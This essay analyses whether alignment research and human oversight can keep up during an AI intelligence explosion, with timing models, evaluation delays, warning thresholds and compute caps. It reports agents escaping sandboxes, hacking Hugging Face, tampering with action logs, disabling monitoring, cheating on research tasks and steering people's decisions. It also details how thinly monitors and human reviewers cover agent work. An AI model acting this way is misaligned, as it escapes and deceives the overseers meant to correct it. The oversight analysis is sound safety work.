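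Errors that copies share also make a large body of research less informative than it looks. Suppose ten papers all conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong for the same reason. A thousand more papers based on that theory would not lower that chance.

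Copies of an AI researcher have the same training, so they tend to have the same ideas and are likely to share a mistaken assumption. Human researchers also share blind spots, but they differ more from one another. Ten thousand years of work by copies could therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same amount of work by human researchers.

Scientists in most fields eventually correct such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error, because they might not discover it until a misaligned system has been released.

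Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems to do this kind of work reliably. A developer could train them on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but people would have trouble confirming that it had, since they can't judge the real task. The other way is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. Existing methods for this don't handle the final step well, where many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason have to be combined.

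They also suggest having agents turn a large body of research into a few new studies that preserve most of its information and that people could check. This would directly reduce the time people spend reviewing, but it is only an idea for future research.

Leike claims, more optimistically, that judging an alignment idea is easier than having one. But he also told Filan that disagreement among alignment researchers is evidence that the problem is hard and the field immature. This is in some tension with his claim, because if experts can't agree on which research by humans is promising, they will probably also disagree about research by AIs, and they will have much more of it to judge.

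*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* attributes a related worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. People want AI systems to solve alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train the systems on their own poor judgements, the systems may reproduce those judgements.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that problems with evaluation can slow the automation of capability research too, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But the solutions may come too late in an intelligence explosion, and some alignment research may remain harder to evaluate than anything else the companies want to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

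None of this gives a value for *a*, but it does mean that people could easily overestimate *a* by counting work as finished when it contains an error nobody has found. They could avoid some of these errors by checking more, but that would increase *h*. If they saved time by not checking at all, the outcome would depend entirely on how well they had aligned the first automated researcher. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) points out that building that researcher would then be the last alignment work people did, and calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

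### Work that has to happen in order

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* attributes another objection to Nate Soares, a pessimist about alignment: some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if others go much faster. Theoretical work is the obvious candidate, because a researcher often can't ask the next question before answering the last one.

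Suppose one part of the theory would take a person 20 years, with every step depending on the one before. An AI researcher would need 16 months at Finnveden's serial speed of 15, and almost five months at Greenblatt's 50. It would need a speed of more than about 100 to finish within ten weeks. Running a thousand copies would help only by letting them explore several possible next steps at once and abandon the bad ones.

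The objection is strongest if the chain includes long experiments, or if people must understand each result before starting the next step. Capability research also has long chains, but developers can often improve a model through many separate changes without a theory of why they work.

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge can find the truth more easily. According to the researcher David Demitri Africa, Google DeepMind's work on debate has moved slowly even though it has very strong teams and access to automation. The teams ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as AI juries whose members made overly similar judgements. This is a single case, but it involves the kind of oversight that bootstrapping would need.

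*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that progress in alignment depends mainly on institutional capacity, so smarter AI systems wouldn't remove the main obstacle. It therefore rejects the assumption that alignment research will become more productive simply because AI systems become more capable, along with the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months. If the paper is right, much of what looks like research time is fixed, and faster AI researchers wouldn't shorten it.

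### A small field and its share of AI labour

Leike expected alignment to gain more from automation than capability research would, because far fewer people work on it and the same amount of help therefore makes a bigger difference. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there were 300 alignment researchers and about 100,000 capability researchers. If AI systems added the work of 30,000 people to each group, alignment would have about a hundred times as much labour as before, and capability research 1.3 times as much.

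Companies are unlikely to divide AI labour equally between alignment and capabilities, but alignment research could still speed up more. Suppose AI systems do the work of a million people, and 5% of that work goes to alignment. Labour then grows about 170-fold for alignment and a little over tenfold for capabilities. If progress grows with the square root of labour, alignment research speeds up 13-fold and capability research about threefold.

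However, these are old estimates for the whole world, and the result depends on AI systems splitting their labour differently from people. If a company devotes 5% of its resources to alignment and keeps that share as AI systems join the work, both kinds of research grow by the same factor, and alignment loses the advantage of being the smaller field.

Michael Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, expects companies to divide AI researchers between capabilities and alignment roughly as they divide human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities. A commenter replied that a constant 5% share for alignment might still be enough, because the AI systems doing the alignment work would become more capable as the problem became harder. Whether it is enough would depend on how difficult alignment is relative to capabilities. Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough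 but thought it probably wouldn't be.

A company could also raise safety research's share of computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a takeoff in which safety research gets 5% of the computing power, capability research gets 50% and customers get the rest. With this split, going from automated machine learning engineering to a top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months. The model assumes that quadrupling capability research's computing power only doubles its pace, so a cut in computing power slows it less than proportionally. If the company moved 15 percentage points from capability research to safety research, safety research would have four times as much computing power and the takeoff would last about 21.5 months.

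On these assumptions, the larger share seems well worth a delay of three and a half months. But a company with a rival two months behind might not be willing to accept that delay.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* suggests that a developer could favour alignment either by building AI systems that are better at alignment research than at capability research, or by building generally capable systems and using them only for alignment. Restricting generally capable systems to alignment would take a lot of security and self-discipline, since they could also earn money by improving products. Leike had the first approach in mind when he told Filan that ordinary machine learning progress would automate running experiments anyway. He thought alignment researchers should concentrate on automating the work particular to their field, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight.

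Commercial motives could also help. Customers don't want an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and a company can't use AI researchers productively if they cheat on their tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment difficulties may hold back capability development, because unsafe systems are of limited use for automated research. In that case *m* would stay low until alignment caught up. But a company that spends on alignment only when misalignment gets in its way has no commercial reason to check whether a system that works well is hiding its aims.

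### Computing power and lasting solutions

Another commenter on Dickens's post thought alignment research might speed up more because much of it needs relatively little computing power. Suppose experiments that can't go faster take up half the time in a capability project and a fifth of the time in an alignment project. If AI researchers do everything else 50 times as fast, the capability project speeds up about twofold and the alignment project more than fourfold. Purely theoretical research might need almost no computing power.

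The same commenter gave a counterexample. Researchers at Anthropic tried to identify the concepts that a model represents internally, and wrote that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model took. Researchers may run small alignment experiments partly because they lack the computing power for larger ones. Dickens added that Anthropic justifies building frontier models by saying that its safety research needs them, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that alignment researchers could rely on theory.

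Alignment might also have a solution that keeps working as systems become more capable. Alignment researchers could then in principle finish their work, unlike capability researchers, who can always look for another improvement. Finding such a solution early would reduce *A* more than any plausible increase in *a* would. Dickens thinks one probably exists but fears that superintelligence will arrive before anyone finds it.

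### Anthropic's test of automated alignment researchers

The best direct evidence on these questions comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley. They asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying instructions hidden in data, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success).

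For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to make the model significantly worse at general tasks.

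The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method for each failure also did better than no extra training. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents needed several benchmarks for each failure to find methods that generalised, since those that optimised for only one didn't find any.

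For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. They took 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

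Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, for two reasons. People had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it.

The result also isn't evidence of a large *a*, because the agents needed about as many hours as the people, although the agents' time included running the experiments. Their clearest advantage was cost, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, which makes it easy to run many of them. Automation is more strongly supported by the finding that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so a person didn't have to supply the starting point for these problems.

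Chen and colleagues also tried something close to a step of bootstrapping. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and brought the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

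That is an impressive result for two and a half days' work, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on that same audit. The audit covered only ten known failures, and the early version had already had some training on alignment-relevant data. The result therefore doesn't show that a weaker system can do most of the work of aligning a stronger one.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the cheating attempts became the reported method for any failure. But these agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection, and one that tried harder might have gone undetected.

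The study's main limitation is that it covered only failures that someone had already worked out how to measure. Agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is new, or too rare to show up in tests. Other failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days. If each test took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. Running more tests at once would help, but the agents could then learn less from earlier results.

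Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to continue, but they also think it may improve more slowly than capability research, which gets feedback more easily. The value of *a* could soon be high for well-measured failures, but the failures nobody can yet measure may determine when the work is finished.

### A model of the race

Li and colleagues extended their model of an intelligence explosion to include oversight, by which they mean alignment, control and monitoring. A fixed share of the AI workforce improves oversight and the rest improves AI software. Better software enlarges both groups. Each kind of research has its own *λ* (returns to labour) and *β* (how quickly ideas get harder to find).

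As the explosion approaches, whether oversight keeps up with capabilities depends on *λ* − *β* for each. For capabilities this is 0.39 with the central values from Chan and colleagues. Oversight falls further and further behind if its value is lower than that, and pulls ahead if it is higher. If *λ* alone is below 0.39 for oversight, oversight levels off while capabilities keep growing. Changing the fixed share of labour doesn't affect which of these happens, unless *λ* − *β* is exactly the same for both.

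A company's spending on alignment can still matter, because a window ends long before software becomes infinitely good. Suppose *λ* is 1.40 for both kinds of research, and *β* is 1.01 for capabilities and 1.2 for oversight, so ideas about oversight get harder to find more quickly than ideas about capabilities. In the long run, the equations imply that the ratio of oversight to capability falls by about 30% whenever software becomes ten times as good.

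Raising the share for oversight from 5% to 20% would make oversight about six times as good at any given level of capability. Software would have to improve roughly 100,000-fold to cancel that gain, which is more than six baseline years of progress if software quality now doubles every four and a half months. Over a window of two baseline years, the share could therefore matter much more than the long-run trend. The oversight values in this example are invented, and different ones could make the gain larger or smaller.

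The company could prevent the explosion altogether by moving a growing share of its AI labour away from capability research. With the central values, capabilities would grow at a steady exponential rate if that share reached 47% by the time software was ten times as good as today, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as good. But slower capability growth doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, almost all the labour eventually goes to oversight and there is no explosion, yet oversight falls behind because new ideas for it get harder to find so quickly.

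Li and colleagues warn against treating the ratio as a measure of safety, because oversight half as good as capabilities might be plenty or nowhere near enough. They recommend measuring how oversight research responds to extra labour, how quickly its ideas get harder to find, and how much companies spend on it.

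## What people can decide, evaluate and correct in the time left

However good oversight research becomes, some steps in using it still require people to understand a result, judge it or authorise what happens next. These steps account for most of the fixed time *h* in the condition *A*/*a* + *h* ≤ *D*/*m*.

When an AI system misbehaves, people have to notice it, work out what happened, judge how dangerous the system is, decide what to do, do it, and check that it worked. Incidents and reviews in 2026 show roughly how long several of these steps took, from a few minutes to almost a year.

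### Noticing a problem and stopping it

The quickest documented response came in September 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, an automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

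OpenAI took much longer to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research did not publish their detailed analyses until 26 August.

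In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

A faulty safeguard can go unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is.

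These durations probably make people look faster than they are, because they cover only problems that somebody eventually found. They also leave out most of the repair. After OpenAI stopped the September run, it still had to close the route the agent had used and make sure other agents couldn't find a similar one.

While a misbehaving agent is still running, its serial speed matters more than the progress multiplier. An agent that thinks at 50 times human speed does about 140 hours of thinking, or three and a half working weeks, in the nearly three hours that OpenAI needed in September. In nine days it does more than five years of full-time work.

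The value of *m* matters more for steps that take weeks, because a more capable successor may arrive before people have finished examining the old system. At an *m* of 10, the 12 weeks of the Medicare case would bring 120 baseline weeks of progress, or 2.3 baseline years. A window of two baseline years would last only about 10 weeks, which is less than those 12 weeks.

### Evaluating a model

Anthropic's August report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. METR published its reviews of that report and of the company's acceleration on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

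So a warning may have been due in July, but no outsider could publicly confirm that until November. The delay did no obvious harm because the risk was low. But the threshold is supposed to give warning before the risk becomes high, and a warning that arrives four months late is much less useful if capabilities are advancing quickly.

Some of those 16 weeks passed before METR started. Anthropic published its report about a month after the cut-off date. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the report but had not. METR then spent 11 weeks on its assessment. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety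 dropped out of the assessment midway.

An evaluator can work faster by examining less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report and called their review relatively lightweight. They published it on 20 October, almost ten weeks after Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. A review like this can find gaps in a company's argument, but it can't discover much that the company left out.

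Time also gives evaluators a chance to gather better evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, shows. METR judged that the report's evidence didn't support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR still agreed with the conclusion in May, because by then its own evaluations had found that the model couldn't do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. If *m* had been 10, the model would have been several generations out of date before that evidence came in.

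Another METR evaluation, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed how AI agents might misbehave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR published it on 19 May, nine weeks after that period ended.

The table converts these delays into baseline weeks. A window two baseline years wide contains 104 of them.

| Step | Weeks of calendar time | Baseline weeks at *m* = 2 | Baseline weeks at *m* = 10 |
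|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | 1.3 | 3 | 13 |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research then publish their analyses | 5.3 | 11 | 53 |
| METR publishes its report on four companies | 9 | 18 | 91 |
| METR assesses Anthropic's acceleration | 11 | 22 | 111 |
| OpenAI reports the Medicare access, counted from the access | 12 | 24 | 120 |
| METR publishes its findings on the models of 15 July | 16 | 32 | 161 |

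When *m* is 2, all of these steps fit into the window with time left over. When *m* is 10, the last three don't fit, and the others fit only if little else needs to happen.

The process could probably be faster than it was in 2026. People would presumably hurry if they believed they had ten weeks, and METR was assessing Anthropic for the first time, so repeating the assessment should be quicker. But a faster developer would also give evaluators more new models and more evidence to examine, and the evaluations themselves are becoming less informative.

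According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have become too easy for its models, which is one reason the August report expressed less confidence about automated research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Alignment tests have a worse problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, and standard alignment tests failed to tell it apart from its ordinary models.

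### The warning thresholds for AI research

AI companies try to save time by deciding in advance which abilities should lead to stronger precautions. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Both precautions are useful, but neither slows development by itself.

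It is hard to say whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

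On 2 November, Anthropic said in a document for its planned stock-market listing that it may soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Pistillo and colleagues. METR published its assessment three days later. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further than METR's official wording. She concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, who oversees that policy, said the company's promised analysis would also state where it stands relative to the threshold, according to ETV Bharat.

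Part of the disagreement is about whether to count only the speed-up that comes from AI. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the total speed-up. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold of 2. At 2.8, the upper end of METR's confidence interval, AI alone would have made it about 2.4 times as fast, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the company has passed the threshold.

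If a rule applies only from 2 upwards, a company can spend months arguing about whether its figure is 1.97 or 2 while its models keep improving, even though the difference hardly matters for safety.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches the Critical level if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. As Pistillo and colleagues note, the company wrote in September 2026 that it didn't yet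 know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems.

OpenAI's Critical level triggers a much stronger response than Anthropic's threshold does, but its speed criterion would be met late. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the baseline speed would make 15 months of baseline progress before meeting it. A window that lasts for one year of baseline progress would already have closed. The other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner, provided OpenAI could recognise one quickly.

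Anthropic's threshold has a similar weakness if measuring the speed-up takes as long as it did in 2026. In the earlier example where *m* grows, an evaluator who needs 16 weeks to confirm that *m* has reached 2, its starting value, would finish when *m* is about 14 and ten days are left.

Setting the threshold lower doesn't help much. In that example, the evaluator would have to start when *m* is about 1.08 to finish by the time *m* reaches 2. Nobody could detect so small an increase, given how wide METR's range for Anthropic was. If the evaluation took four weeks, it could start when *m* is about 1.65, which is closer to something people can measure. So faster measurement helps more than a lower threshold, and companies could speed it up by collecting the same data continuously and giving evaluators access before anyone suspects that a threshold is near.

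### What people still do

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, use the word "Handoff" more broadly than Carlsmith does, to mean the whole process of AI companies delegating their research to AI agents. They divide this process into three parts, which are at different stages.

Companies have delegated nearly all of the execution of the work to AI systems. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. AI systems also generate training data and supply the feedback that other models learn from.

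People have also delegated much of the review to AI. AI monitors read what the agents do, and people see only a small selection of the cases the monitors flag. OpenAI's figures imply that the company sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' activity for further review.

Decision-making is the least automated part of AI research. It includes choosing research questions and experiments, and authorising steps that would be hard to reverse, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. People still make the most important of these decisions, but in one Anthropic project the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was to set the overall direction. Pistillo and colleagues say companies expect to have automated the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

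Delegating the execution of AI research to agents could narrow or widen what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It could narrow the gap because researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and agents leave far more detailed records than people do. But researchers also lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work, they have more to check, and companies may employ fewer of them. Companies could also use the time saved to advance capabilities instead of improving oversight, which would widen the gap.

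### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's figures show that people check very little of its agents' work. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of that work each week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week on the platform the figures cover. People therefore read about one transcript in every one to two million.

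These numbers look worse than they are, because the 50 come from flagged transcripts that other AI systems have already filtered and summarised. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the 50 as high-priority cases. Anthropic also runs a second monitor that checks each action before an agent can carry it out, faster than any human reviewer could. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

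But then most of what people learn depends on how well the AI filter works. If it chose the 50 at random, a flagged transcript that showed real sabotage would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filter has to do far better than chance, and if it consistently underrates one kind of sabotage, people may never see an example of it. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

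Anthropic could employ more reviewers. If each flagged transcript took ten minutes to read, about 400 people working full time could read all 100,000 in a week, which would be expensive but possible for a company of Anthropic's size. Reading every transcript would take at least 200,000 people. The ten minutes are a guess, and a long piece of agent work could take hours to understand. If the agents' output grew tenfold and the same share were flagged, Anthropic would need 4,000 reviewers instead of 400.

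Reviewers are also slower than the agents they check. Anthropic says reviewers almost always look at a transcript within a week, or within a few days when a model is new. At an *m* of 10, a one-week delay equals ten baseline weeks.

An emergency would make the delay much longer. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them. A company would surely assign more people, but they might not know the system well, and the agents could cause new flags in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report how long they take to review and fix a flagged problem. If that time suddenly grew, a government would know that human review was failing and that it might have to intervene.

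### Letting AI systems evaluate for people

AI evaluators could speed up along with AI researchers. People don't have to read millions of transcripts if a trustworthy system reads them and summarizes what matters in a page.

This works very well where a simple procedure can confirm the result. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI produced a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody has to read them, because a fairly simple program can check each step of a formal proof. People mainly need to make sure that the proven theorem is the one they wanted.

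No such program can check a claim that a new model is safe to deploy. An AI evaluator has to interpret mixed evidence, and people have to decide whether to believe its interpretation. If the evaluator is a copy or close relative of the system it examines, it may overlook the same things. It might even cooperate with the system, although that would require much more serious misalignment than a shared blind spot.

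Agents have also interfered with monitoring directly, and even an excellent evaluator would see nothing while monitoring is off. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started deployments with monitoring switched off, and quote Anthropic as acknowledging "simple ways to disable monitoring".

People may also defer to an AI adviser too easily. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant had an AI agent that was secretly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. This is less alarming if they would often have chosen it anyway. But if there were two equally attractive options, they would have chosen it about half the time without the agent, so the agents would still have changed many decisions. Requiring approval from a person who accepts nearly everything an agent recommends takes time and adds little protection.

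Companies could measure how often their monitors and human reviewers miss flaws in AI agents' work. Airport security in the United States projects images of weapons onto baggage inspectors' X-ray screens to see whether the inspectors notice. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies run a similar test by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The companies would also give managers some deliberately bad proposals and count how many they reject. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

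Such a test would show how far people can rely on AI evaluators to find the kinds of flaw that testers can think of. It would be less informative about flaws the testers don't understand. People could reasonably have AI systems read everything and point out specific evidence, instead of asking them for an overall verdict. People could then check that evidence themselves, though this would save less time than accepting a verdict.

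### Deciding in advance

Progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so Chan and colleagues argue that people must prepare beforehand and act on those preparations as evidence comes in. Many decisions can be prepared this way. A company can decide today who may stop a training run at night, and it can give outside evaluators access before it needs their opinion. It can also let a monitor suspend an agent without human approval, which would have cut most of the two and a half hours from OpenAI's September incident.

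A company can also decide which choices it will never leave to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates such as starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or weakening the monitoring of agents. They found it unclear which of these decisions companies have promised to reserve for humans. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as AI takes over more of its research, but it has not named them.

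Other decisions must wait for facts that nobody has yet. No one can decide in advance whether a surprising test result is a warning or a fault in the test, whether a safety argument for a new kind of system is convincing, or whether a repair has removed a model's bad behaviour or only taught the model to hide it. Checking a repair also requires a new evaluation. If each evaluation takes four weeks, checking one failed repair and one successful one takes at least eight weeks of a ten-week window.

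Governments face a similar limit when their response has to happen outside a computer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Although factories and stockpiles can be prepared in advance, millions of people can't agree in advance on how to live with a new technology. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that institutions already need years to understand and respond to a technology.

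Regular reviews also let people decide in advance, but only if they come often enough. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company is to publish a risk report every three to six months, and senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must agree to large advances in capability, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. At an *m* of 10, developers would make two and a half to five baseline years of progress between reports, so a window two baseline years wide could fall entirely between two of them. A report after every half baseline year of progress would avoid this, but the company would then have to produce one every two and a half weeks, and the August report was 186 pages long.

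Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so he regards it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. This matters most for decisions made in advance, because the pressure to abandon them will be greatest when the time comes to act on them. Such decisions save time only if the company still wants to follow them.

People can at least decide beforehand what happens while they make the judgements that have to wait. Companies usually continue development until someone finds a reason to stop. They could instead agree not to start the next training run, or not to let a new model work on its successor, until people have finished evaluating the current one. This wouldn't shorten an 11-week evaluation, but the company's capabilities would advance much less during it.

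## Proposals to slow the window down

If a company doesn't start its next training run until people have evaluated the current model, *m* falls and the window lasts longer, although its width stays the same. In the earlier example, five weeks of alignment work and six weeks of fixed steps took about 11 weeks, slightly longer than the window lasted. If developers lowered *m* from 10 to 5 and alignment research stayed ten times faster, the window would last about 21 weeks, and the same work would finish with almost ten weeks to spare.

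A slowdown can help even if it slows alignment research just as much, because the six weeks of fixed time take up a smaller share of a longer window. If both kinds of research ran at five times the old speed, the alignment work would take about ten weeks instead of five. Adding the fixed time brings the total to 16 weeks, which fits into the 21-week window. Slowing both to about 8.6 times the old speed would be just enough.

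### Limits on AI labour and computing power

Automated capability research depends on AI agents and chips, so a cap on either would slow it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. He was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published two essays on slowing AI progress that autumn. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and did not propose any values.

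Thresholds target dangerous models more precisely than caps do, because a company can use the same chips for harmless research or for a dangerous model. But a threshold can't stop anything until somebody has measured the model's capabilities and judged its safeguards. METR took 11 weeks to assess the acceleration at one company. Inspectors could count chips much faster, although they would also have to find out which chips a company was using for research and which for its customers.

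A cap would have to be tight. If quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace, as in the takeoff model described earlier, then lowering *m* from 10 to 5 requires removing three-quarters of that computing power. A limit on AI labour alone might have to be even tighter. If research labour counts for a third of total research effort, a company would have to give up seven-eighths of its research labour to halve the total effort.

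The company could give alignment research the computing power it takes from capability research. In the same takeoff model, capability research gets 50% of the computing power and safety research gets 5%. Moving three-quarters of capability research's share would give safety research 8.5 times as much as before. If extra computing power brought the same returns as in capability research, safety research would run almost three times as fast, and the five weeks of alignment work in the example would take less than two. The returns may well be lower for alignment, but slowing capability research would also have lengthened the window.

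Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, fears that rules of this kind will end up treating any use of AI in AI research as a danger, though he supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input for making better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for building more railways, from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in METR's assessment of Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion, since he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks.

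Ball opposes a ban on weak recursion, partly because companies also use AI to monitor their agents, secure their networks and study alignment. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, which would lower *a* along with *m*, but a weaker one against a cap that exempts safety work. The distinction also doesn't address the argument about time, because a company could raise *m* far above 2 while people still chose the goals and AI systems did nearly everything else. Ball writes that weak recursion could make AI capabilities grow faster over the next year or so than ever before.

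Another objection to caps is that unused computing power makes progress jump when the cap ends. Suppose a cap holds *m* at 5 by removing three-quarters of the computing power for capability research, and the company's stock of chips doubles while the cap is in place. If the company then lifts the cap all at once, capability research gets eight times as much computing power and *m* rises to about 14.

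But with twice as many chips, *m* would have reached 14 without the cap too, so the jump restores the pace but doesn't make up for the progress the cap prevented. The objection is more serious if a company stops only its large training runs, because its researchers can keep collecting improvements and put them all into the next model. People would then face one large step in capability instead of several small ones they could have studied. Lifting a cap gradually, and restricting research as well as training, would reduce both problems.

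### Waiting before a model works on its successor

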